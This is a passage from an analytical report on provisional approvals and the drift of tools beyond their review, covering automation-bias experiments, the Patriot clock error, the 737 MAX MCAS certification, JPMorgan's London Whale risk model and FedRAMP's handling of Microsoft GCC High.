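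Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. An adviser, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then gave an opinion, and respondents could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and its advice was randomly right or wrong.

Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's background in AI. The estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for people who knew least, peaked at 25%, and dropped to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners. The data compare different people at a single moment, so they don't predict how one employee's trust will develop.

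People were only slightly more likely to change their answer when the AI was described as well tested, a difference of less than two percentage points. This suggests that a label such as "pilot" or "under evaluation" may do little to keep users cautious.

But much of this reliance may not have been bias, because many respondents were close to guessing and had nothing to lose by taking advice. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and only two possible answers, respondents got just over half of the aircraft right.

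Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate bias, they used only the easier rounds, where looking carefully at the picture could settle the answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials in which it was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% and 18%.

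Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training might explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the surveys were three years apart, and no adjustment can correct for that. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge of AI didn't change enough in that time to matter, but this is hard to believe of university students between 2022 and 2025.

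The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion by far the more common error. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the respondent's first answer. Respondents who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then be counted as rejecting the advice.

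Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still undergoing testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration. In the experiment, however, the "tested" advisers were right no more often than the others, so the cadets were trusting a claim that had no bearing on accuracy. Users who trust an approval are in a similar position if nobody has updated it since the tool's use changed.

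The surveys provide weak evidence about the effect of urgency. Respondents in the nine countries were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer in the harder rounds, but those rounds both added time pressure and hid parts of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear.

Neither survey could show trust growing with use, because the type of adviser varied from round to round and respondents got feedback only during practice. On that question, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Horowitz and Kahn cite research finding that visible failures make people distrust even a system that is normally very reliable. Together, these findings support *trust bred by past success*, though a visible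 failure may undo that trust.

Language models complicate this because their errors often look plausible, as Kahn and colleagues note of current AI. A clerk who never notices a chatbot's mistakes may relax her checks as much as if it made none. An experiment on repeated chatbot use would therefore have to track the errors users notice separately from the ones they miss.

### What short experiments leave out

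The cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, and most escalation studies end after one decision to continue. Studies that follow people past that point have conflicting results.

The aircraft surveys also required people to answer before they saw any advice. Answering first is a safeguard, so the results may understate reliance in an office where software drafts the decision and a person signs it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The planner whose schedule goes out automatically unless she objects within ten minutes is exposed to that error.

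Approvers could also reject an estimate with one click, and the cadets could ignore their adviser. These experiments therefore can't measure how difficult or expensive it is to switch, or the pressure on people who have no approved alternative.

None of these experiments followed an institution's approval process, let alone for years. Kahn and colleagues propose team experiments on a related problem, in which an organization instructs staff through its own procedures to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. In a longer version, researchers could give twenty teams a tool approved for one task, then connect it to much more of the work in ten of those teams. After three months, they would announce a serious fault and measure how long each team took to return to the approved use.

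## What accident and loss inquiries found

Official inquiries into a missile battery, an airliner and a bank's risk model each describe software that grew beyond what its reviewers had examined. It is less clear how much that growth contributed to the harm, and people at the companies behind the airliner and the risk model have disputed parts of the official accounts.

### A missile battery that stayed on for 100 hours

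On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery protecting Dhahran's air base did not fire at the Scud. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, investigated, and its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a small error in how the battery's computer kept time.

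Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at each site to avoid detection. The Army later adapted it for use against short-range ballistic missiles, but nobody had used it against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. Commanders generally kept the batteries in permanent positions in Saudi Arabia and Israel, and some crews left them running.

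A Patriot radar first searches a wide area. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next and then processes only a small area around that point, called the *range gate*. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and can fire. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

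The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To turn the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. Its registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. A hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, or 3.6 million ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

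A third of a second is a long time when the target covers more than a kilometre and a half every second. GAO calculated the error for several running times:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply that the Scud flew at about 2,000 metres a second, but GAO elsewhere gives its speed as Mach 5, or roughly 1,700 metres a second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, and the battery would still have missed the target. Army officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. By that reckoning, the battery lost the ability to track Scuds more than three days before the 100-hour mark.

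The Army had two weeks' warning. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used recorders, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software. The data showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Officials in Alabama thought the Israelis were unusual in running the system for so long, but they confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February.

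Officials did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run, although the calculation is short. The shift grows steadily with time, so a 20% shift after eight hours means a 50% shift after 20. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. Officials told GAO they had assumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The battery at Dhahran had been on for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it must have been switched on at about the time of that warning, or earlier.

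A crew that knew the limit could have stayed within it by rebooting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

An earlier explanation attributed the failure more to the missile's speed. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), an online post, summarizes a June 1991 *Aviation Week* article, according to which this Scud flew faster than usual and exceeded limits in the tracking software. GAO's account has better support because its staff checked the Army's analysis against the program itself, and Army officials generally agreed with the facts. The two explanations overlap, since the same clock error causes a larger tracking error when the target is faster. GAO established why the battery did not fire, but a Patriot that tracked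 the Scud might still have missed it.

### A flight-control function that grew during certification

The Patriot's users operated it in ways it was not designed for, whereas Boeing's own engineers changed the design of the 737 MAX while the FAA was still certifying the aircraft.

The 737 MAX has different engines from earlier 737s, and they sit in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with earlier models. This software moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

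A Lion Air MAX crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the nose down in each crash because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was about to stall.

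The FAA then asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, in which a pilot banks and pulls back steadily harder. Test pilots fly these turns to check an aircraft's handling, and airline passengers should never experience them. Boeing then modified the software for low speeds, where the nose tended to pitch up when the wing met the air at a steep angle.

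The stabilizer has less effect at lower speeds, so the low-speed version of MCAS had to move it further. The maximum movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In a letter to the FAA, the team's chair, Christopher Hart, described this as a change from "a relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system".

Each change made the others more dangerous. MCAS, which was designed for a rare manoeuvre, could now act soon after take-off, when the aircraft was near the ground, and could move the tail four times as far as before. The FAA's account of the later redesign (2022) lists as separate safety issues MCAS's reliance on one sensor, the amount of movement it could command and a reset that let it repeat the command. If the sensor kept giving a false reading, pilots who corrected the first movement would soon face another.

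### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing applied for certification in June 2012, and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some certification documents were not updated as MCAS changed during those years. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments, and it failed to identify how the changes might add to the pilots' workload. It also did not present MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, so a reviewer had to piece it together from long and fragmented documents.

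The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. Most aviation authorities do this, and the team did not object to it in principle. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the function and could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn.

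The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the low-speed change. In the same report, key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said they did not know about it, though their decisions depended on it.

Boeing also assumed in its safety case that a pilot would, as the FAA guidance it used put it, "take immediate action to reduce or eliminate high control forces", for instance by adjusting the stabilizer. The crews in both accidents acted differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, pointed out one reason in 2019. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault that might cause it, so its test pilots did not have to cope with the other alerts that such a fault sets off.

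A report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, published in September 2020, describes earlier signs of trouble. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had also agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. This is unusually direct evidence of *supplier revenue* as a pressure, since the contract tied Boeing's revenue to a regulator's decision.

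The Joint Authorities Technical Review was told of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA. It also found that the FAA office supervising them was short of staff and that some of its engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the MAX.

The team also concluded that the FAA had followed its rule for certifying changes to an existing aircraft. That rule lets a manufacturer focus on the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect. The rule worked for changes considered separately but did not adequately address their combined effects. Boeing based MCAS partly on data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration, without examining closely enough whether they were still valid. Better compliance with the same rule would not necessarily have exposed the problem.

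After the first crash, the FAA had another chance to review the software. On 7 November 2018 it ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots how to respond if the stabilizer moved on its own. In an analysis the next month, which the House investigators later published, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it three days after the second crash.

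### Disputes over Boeing's conduct

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the international team had found Boeing withheld key information from pilots and regulators. In his letter to the FAA, Hart more cautiously asked whether "inadequate communications" were partly responsible for the failure to foresee what a stronger MCAS could do. Unlike withholding information, poor communication can happen without anyone choosing to keep the FAA uninformed.

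In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. But a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. That defence is at least plausible, because so many of Boeing's documents no longer matched the design.

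Investigators also disagree about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report attributed the false sensor reading to an electrical fault that dated from the aircraft's production. The NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor and that the report gave too little attention to the crew's actions. Either way, MCAS should not have been able to endanger an aircraft because of one bad reading. The dispute matters more for judging the crew and the manufacturer than for deciding whether the software had come to do more than its review covered.

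### A risk model approved with repairs outstanding

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives held by its Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Bruno Iksil, a trader in London, held positions so large that the press called him the "London Whale". *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) gives an overview of the case.

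The portfolio was meant to protect the bank if borrowers failed to repay their debts. It consisted mainly of credit default swaps, which resemble insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. Unlike with most insurance, the buyer does not have to own the debt, so traders can also use swaps to speculate.

In December 2011 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, told the office to shrink the portfolio because new international rules were about to raise the capital the bank had to hold against such risks. But the traders also had to keep down the cost of selling positions and preserve their chance to profit from bankruptcies. Iksil suggested buying more protection on risky companies and paying for some of it by selling protection on safer ones. As a result, the portfolio, which had grown from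 $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, grew to $157 billion over the next three months.

To control this kind of risk, banks use *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose over a set period at a chosen level of confidence. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $60 million at 95% confidence should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty, but VaR does not indicate how much more.

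A common way to calculate VaR is to apply past market movements to today's holdings. An analyst might calculate what the present portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 200 trading days and rank the results. The tenth-worst loss, the cutoff for the worst 5% of days, is roughly the VaR. If the data understate every market movement by half, each calculated loss, and therefore the VaR, is about half as large. A trader under a fixed VaR limit could then hold about twice as much without breaching it.

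In January 2012 the office exceeded its own VaR limit for four consecutive days and pushed the whole bank over its limit. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a hearing record of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, contains internal emails from the office's staff, who were already waiting for a new VaR model. One employee wrote that they should "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Another expected final approval on a Monday and added that "limit issues should therefore cease". In the meantime Dimon approved a temporary exception to the bank-wide limit. The request for his approval said the new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million.

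The new model ran on a set of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data from one to another by hand. In a draft of their review, the bank's reviewers called the calculation "error prone, and not easily scalable" and asked the office to re-examine the quality of its data, but the office was told in the same correspondence to go ahead.

The bank later set up a task force, which reported its findings in January 2013. According to a summary by Calleam, a consultancy, the model's reviewers relied mostly on test results that the office had supplied. They did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, because they reasoned that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. They required the office to automate the calculation, but the task force found that nobody checked whether it had.

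The new model took effect for 27 January. The bank's total VaR fell by $53 million, from a revised figure of about $161 million the day before to $108 million, which brought it under the $125 million limit. The traders had not sold enough to explain the drop, and the bank's daily report attributed it to the model.

### The averaging error

Months later the task force found a mistake in the spreadsheets. The model needed to know how much certain rates had changed, including the hazard rates that express how likely a borrower is to default. The modeler had intended to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates:

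(new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2).

The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead:

(new − old) ÷ (new + old).

Suppose a hazard rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. Dividing the change, 0.2, by the average of the two rates, 2.1, gives the intended result of about 9.5%. The spreadsheet divides by their sum, 4.2, and gives about 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, this error halves every result.

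The task force thought that the formula error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but it could not tell by how much, partly because it did not know whether the error affected every instrument. The new method also differed from the old one in other ways, so the error may not explain the whole fall in VaR, even though the VaR also fell by about half. The spreadsheets had other problems too. In April staff found that faulty market data had made the office's VaR about $10 million too low for five business days.

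The bank went back to the old model in May. That month, Dimon told investors that the office had taken more risk than the bank had thought, because the new model had been inadequate.

### What the model did and did not cause

The model removed a warning while the traders were building up their positions, so the harm it did depends on what managers would have done if the warning had continued. They had already obtained one exception to the VaR limit and might well have asked for another. Since mid-January the office had also been over a limit on its sensitivity to credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. When a colleague raised this, one employee replied, "I have no memory of this limit," and suggested revising it along with the others.

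Another of the bank's models gave a much worse estimate in March, when its quantitative research group calculated a potential loss of roughly $6 billion under a measure that the new capital rules required. Someone who saw early results wrote that they "look like garbage". A colleague objected that the office's own worst-case estimate, at the same level of confidence, was far below $2 billion. The eventual loss was $6.2 billion. The closeness of the two figures does not prove that the larger estimate was sound, because other investors learned of JPMorgan's positions and traded against the bank while it tried to sell. But the episode shows that staff questioned an unfavorable estimate after accepting a favorable one from a flawed model.

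On 23 March, nearly eight weeks after the new VaR model took effect, Ina Drew, who ran the office, ordered the traders to stop. She had learned that day that the portfolio had breached a different limit, on the loss the office would suffer if credit spreads widened by a tenth.

Accounts differ on how much the model contributed to the loss. *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, says the bank's task force mainly blamed a misguided plan to reduce the capital requirement while keeping the portfolio profitable, and a series of management failures. In the task force's account, the model was one weakness among several.

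The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations considered the conduct more serious. It grouped much of its evidence under headings such as hiding losses, disregarding limits and misinforming investors and regulators. One exhibit lists the portfolio's loss for 10 April first as $5.7 million and then as $395 million. Zeissler and colleagues explain that the traders had been valuing their positions at whichever end of the range of market prices suited them, rather than in the middle. If the traders were concealing losses, managers would have lacked full information even with a perfect VaR model.

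People at the bank also disagreed about who had understood the risk. In a letter to the subcommittee, Braunstein defended his public description of the portfolio as a hedge, saying he had meant its design and past performance. Drew had told a bank regulator that executives including Dimon fully understood the office's investment decisions. In the *Fortune* article *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, Gandel (2013) doubted that the task force was independent, because it largely adopted Dimon's own view of his responsibility. These doubts cast little doubt on the spreadsheet error, which the bank had little reason to invent because it reflects badly on the bank. They matter more for the task force's judgement of how far up the bank the blame should go.

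### How the cases fare on the three-part test

| Case | Documented limit | Growth | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | A design for a few hours at one site | Fixed positions, much faster targets and over 100 hours of running | Six software changes in the Gulf conflict, but no calculation of a safe running time |
| MCAS | Certification documents based on an earlier, weaker version | Low-speed use and 2.5 degrees of movement instead of 0.6 | Safety assessments that Boeing did not consistently update |
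| VaR model | Approval that required automation | Control over the risk limits of a portfolio that tripled | No check on whether the repairs had happened |

The Patriot fits the test best, though its limit on running time was weaker than it first appears. GAO describes how the designers expected crews to use the system but mentions no order against running it longer, so a crew that left its battery on may not have known it was breaking a limit. The Army kept reviewing the software but ran an endurance test only after the attack.

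Boeing strengthened MCAS before the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, so the two airlines were flying an approved design. The drift was between the version that key reviewers had examined and the one that the FAA certified. Counting only growth after approval as drift would exclude MCAS, even though its reviewers' knowledge was more out of date than in any of the other cases.

The VaR model is the most doubtful of the three cases. The bank used it for exactly the job its reviewers had approved it for, and they knew about the manual process when they approved it. The portfolio drifted from its original purpose more clearly than the model did. According to an email from a bank regulator, JPMorgan had set up the portfolio to offset losses in a credit crisis, and Dimon later told the Senate that it "morphed into something" that created new risks instead. The main fault with the model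 was that nobody enforced the conditions of its approval.

Of the three tools, only the MAX was expensive to do without, because airlines had to ground their new aircraft until the FAA cleared a redesigned version in November 2020. JPMorgan still had its old model and returned to it, and a Patriot crew could have restored the clock in about a minute. The difficulty of switching therefore explains little about why the Army and the bank stayed outside safe limits, although it may help explain why the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash.

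The inquiries found clearer evidence of other pressures. Responsibility was most divided in the MCAS case, where knowledge was scattered among Boeing's engineers, its technical pilots and different parts of the FAA. Urgency appears in the Patriot record, where war slowed delivery of the corrected software, and in JPMorgan's emails about limits the office had already exceeded. The bank also had a direct financial reason to prefer the new models. In December 2011 its staff estimated that model changes could cut about $7 billion from the portfolio's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank must hold.

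*Trust bred by past success* has some of the best experimental support, but it is harder to find in these records. The JPMorgan portfolio had produced steady revenue through 2011, and Boeing's reuse of earlier data suggests confidence in an earlier design, but neither inquiry shows that reviewers relaxed because of a good record. Inquiries may be bad at detecting this because people write emails about deadlines and limits, and seldom about a check they no longer think necessary.

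In each case, someone held written evidence of the problem before the worst of the harm. The Army had the Israeli data, Boeing had the result of its own simulator test, and JPMorgan's reviewers had described the calculation as error-prone. Better communication would probably have helped at Dhahran, where the crew only needed to know that 20 hours was too long to run the system continuously. It might also have helped the FAA's certification engineers. It would have helped less at JPMorgan, where the reviewers knew about the manual spreadsheets and had the power to refuse the model, but approved it anyway.

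## Provisional approvals that could no longer be refused

JPMorgan's reviewers could have refused the new risk model without much disruption, because the bank still had its old one. Refusal is harder when people already depend on the tool under review. A *provisional approval* is permission to use a tool before its review is finished or before the conditions of approval are met. It helps an organization that needs a tool quickly, but each month of use makes a later refusal more disruptive. A Microsoft cloud product spread through the US government in this way. England's National Health Service (NHS) reached a similar difficulty by another route, starting with a £1 emergency contract.

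### How FedRAMP lets agencies start early

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, reviews the security of cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers instead of the customer's. The Obama administration created it to support its 2011 "Cloud First" policy, which told agencies to use cloud services whenever a secure, reliable and affordable one existed. Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted each service itself. FedRAMP's principle was "do once, use many times", meaning that one good review would serve the whole government.

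In March 2026, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica described how this worked in practice. Because FedRAMP's small team could not keep up with applications from suppliers, many agencies took what officials call the agency path. The supplier hires an accredited assessment firm to test the service against federal standards. An agency then reviews the service itself and, if satisfied, authorizes it for its own use. FedRAMP's staff check the work last, and if they authorize the service, every other agency can rely on the result.

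The agency does not have to wait for that last step before deploying the service. Meanwhile, FedRAMP can list the service as "in process" in its online catalogue, the Marketplace. This is defensible for the first agency, whose own official has examined the service and accepted the risk, but less so for a second agency that sees the listing and assumes the hardest part of the review is finished.

Many agencies already used cloud services without FedRAMP's authorization. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) reports that 15 of 24 agencies did not always use the program, although the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required it. One of them used 90 cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized, and the other 14 together used 157. GAO also examined four agencies' authorizations and found that they did not consistently cover the required elements. OMB was not effectively monitoring agencies'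 compliance, and GAO did not consider that problem fixed until after OMB issued new rules in July 2024. Some agencies were still using unauthorized services when GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) came out, even though the number of authorizations had risen by 60% in four years.

### The review of GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government information. It includes email, file storage and the Teams meeting software. It entered the federal government through the Justice Department. The department allowed only US citizens to work on its computer systems unless it granted a waiver, so some officials worried about who might see court and law enforcement records in the cloud. The department's IT specialists thought GCC High could meet that standard. In early 2020, after an outside assessment and the department's own evaluation,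 deputy chief information officer Melinda Rogers authorized GCC High, and it was soon in use across the department.

Her decision put GCC High on the Marketplace as "in process", and the application reached FedRAMP in April 2020. Reviewers soon noticed that a basic document was missing, according to ProPublica, which obtained internal memos and meeting minutes and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

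FedRAMP's reviewers wanted a data-flow diagram, which shows how information travels between servers and where it is encrypted and decrypted. An email that is encrypted for most of its route can still be read by anyone who intercepts it where it is unencrypted. Microsoft said that drawing this diagram for every service in GCC High would be too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where encryption began and ended. FedRAMP supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft sent back never had enough detail. One former reviewer told ProPublica that the review never got past Exchange to the other services.

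In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers stole emails from senior officials who used GCC, the cheaper version of the product, which FedRAMP had authorized years before. The White House asked FedRAMP for a briefing. Brian Conrad, its interim director, left believing he had support for holding Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, he ended the review of GCC High. "We still lack visibility into the security gaps," he wrote to Microsoft, which would have to start again if it still wanted authorization.

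The review took 480 hours over the three and a half years since April 2020, or about 11 hours a month. FedRAMP spent most of those years waiting, while Microsoft could sell the product. The delay did hurt Microsoft somewhat, and a Justice official recalled its representative complaining that the company could not get GCC High "out into the market full sail". But a supplier that could not sell at all before authorization would have had a much stronger reason to produce the diagrams, or to say early on that it couldn't.

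### The dispute over the diagrams

Microsoft disputes that it withheld anything. John Bergin, who represented it in the talks, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" and said of the company's drawings, "There was always something missing because there was no standard." A spokesperson added that suppliers had to guess how much detail FedRAMP wanted. In 2019, GAO found that FedRAMP's guidance on requirements and responsibilities was not always clear, which partly supports this complaint.

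An unclear request is a good explanation for a poor first answer, but a much less convincing one for three years of poor answers. FedRAMP sent Microsoft a template, and its reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, partly because they rest on decades-old code. Microsoft acknowledges that it faces a unique challenge here but says its services meet federal requirements.

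A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 two assessment firms, Coalfire and its replacement Kratos, privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could not get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Microsoft had hired and paid both firms. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because it knew a firm might hesitate to criticize its own client in an official report.

Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft "submitted all requisite diagrams to meet FedRAMP-defined requirements". That is hard to reconcile with Bergin's admission that something was always missing, unless the formal requirements were so loose that a diagram could meet them without showing where encryption happened. In that case FedRAMP shares the blame, because it could have put what it kept asking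 Microsoft for into its written requirements for every supplier. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective plan that could have led to the firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

Rogers, whom Microsoft hired in 2025, stands by her authorization. Through the company, she says FedRAMP's approach "was misguided and improperly dismissed" the Justice Department's evaluations. Microsoft says her hiring was unrelated to her decisions about GCC High. Her criticism has some merit, because FedRAMP's principle of reviewing once depends on trusting someone else's review. But FedRAMP's staff had lost trust in the earlier reviews after GAO found gaps in agencies' work and the assessors reportedly expressed doubts about their own.

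### How refusal became too expensive

In December 2023 the two sides met in Washington at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP. Bergin told FedRAMP that it "should essentially just accept" the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor, and Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, backed him.

She had reasons to want the authorization. Without it, as ProPublica points out, she would be the official responsible if somebody hacked GCC High. The department could not easily stop using a product it had deployed everywhere, and it also thought the cloud was an improvement on old government data centres.

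By then GCC High had spread well beyond the Justice Department. *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)* (Wakeman, 2024), a post by a Microsoft security architect, lists Homeland Security, the FBI and the Treasury among the agencies that had authorized it for their own use. The post was mainly for defense contractors, which the Pentagon required to use cloud services with FedRAMP authorization or an equivalent. Microsoft advertised GCC High as equivalent.

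Wakeman explains that a supplier had to complete every step toward an agency authorization except the review by FedRAMP's own program office. Contractors could therefore rely on the same assessments that FedRAMP's staff had found inadequate. He describes the unresolved matters as "outstanding administrative concerns". Six months before Wakeman published the post, Conrad had ended the review because Microsoft had not explained how it protected data.

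Contractors that used the product shared the uncertainty and now had a stake in a review they had taken no part in. In another Microsoft post, *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?*, Salmon (2024) warned them that assessors would ask for evidence about any cloud service FedRAMP had not authorized. Some contractors began to fear that they were breaking the Pentagon's rules and might lose work, and Pentagon officials phoned FedRAMP to ask about the stalemate.

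A new permanent director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a new team. They set aside the argument about diagrams and tried to work from other evidence. They finished reviewing only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found basic problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. Their summary reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says FedRAMP never sent it this feedback. Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him.

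According to the same summary, the reason to approve GCC High anyway was that a refusal would affect several agencies already using it. The team thought it "better value" to authorize the product with conditions, and FedRAMP did so on December 26, 2024.

### Whether approval was the right choice by then

The team may have been right, given that agencies were already using the product. Suppose, with invented figures, that flaws in a product will cost each agency that uses it an average of $3 million. An agency that hasn't adopted the product can buy a rival for an extra $1 million, while one that already uses it would have to spend $5 million to switch. Refusing approval before anyone adopts the product is sensible, because each agency spends $1 million to avoid $3 million in harm, but refusing it after adoption would make each agency spend $5 million to avoid the same harm.

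The number of agencies already using the product doesn't affect whether the harm from its flaws outweighs the cost of moving off it. With a hundred agencies instead of one, both are a hundred times higher. FedRAMP's summary mentions the agencies that a refusal would affect, but a security failure would harm the same agencies, and a reviewer had told the Justice Department that FedRAMP could not "even quantify the unknowns".

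There is also a choice between approval and refusal. Suppose 20 agencies use the product and 30 more are considering it:

| Decision | Existing users | New users | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve for everyone | 20 × $3 million | 30 × $3 million | $150 million |
| Refuse for everyone | 20 × $5 million | 30 × $1 million | $130 million |
| Let existing users stay, but admit no new ones | 20 × $3 million | 30 × $1 million | $90 million |

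The result depends on the invented figures, and a split decision would have been awkward for contractors who needed FedRAMP's status to satisfy the Pentagon. But existing users' dependence on GCC High is only a reason to let them keep using it, while FedRAMP's authorization made it available across the government.

GCC High is a stronger case on the three-part test than any of the three from the accident and loss inquiries. The Justice Department had approved the product for its own use, other agencies and contractors adopted it, and FedRAMP's reviewers never finished their review, according to its own papers. But agencies that deployed it broke no rule, because the rules allowed use during review.

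Two of the seven pressures are unusually easy to document. *Switching cost* appears in FedRAMP's written reason for the decision, and *supplier revenue* appears in Microsoft's marketing and in the fees assessors earned from the company they assessed. Responsibility was also badly divided. Bergin argued that judging security was the assessors' job and that FedRAMP should have taken its complaints to Kratos. *Trust bred by past success* explains very little here, at least among FedRAMP's reviewers. They told the Justice Department they found a problem whenever they managed to see inside part of the system.

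### Conditions on GCC High

FedRAMP attached two safeguards to its approval. First, Microsoft had to accept continued oversight. This included plans with milestones for dealing with the remaining items, according to *Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026), the company's reply to ProPublica. Second, FedRAMP wrote a cover report that listed the product's deficiencies, noted unknown risks and advised agencies to examine the package carefully.

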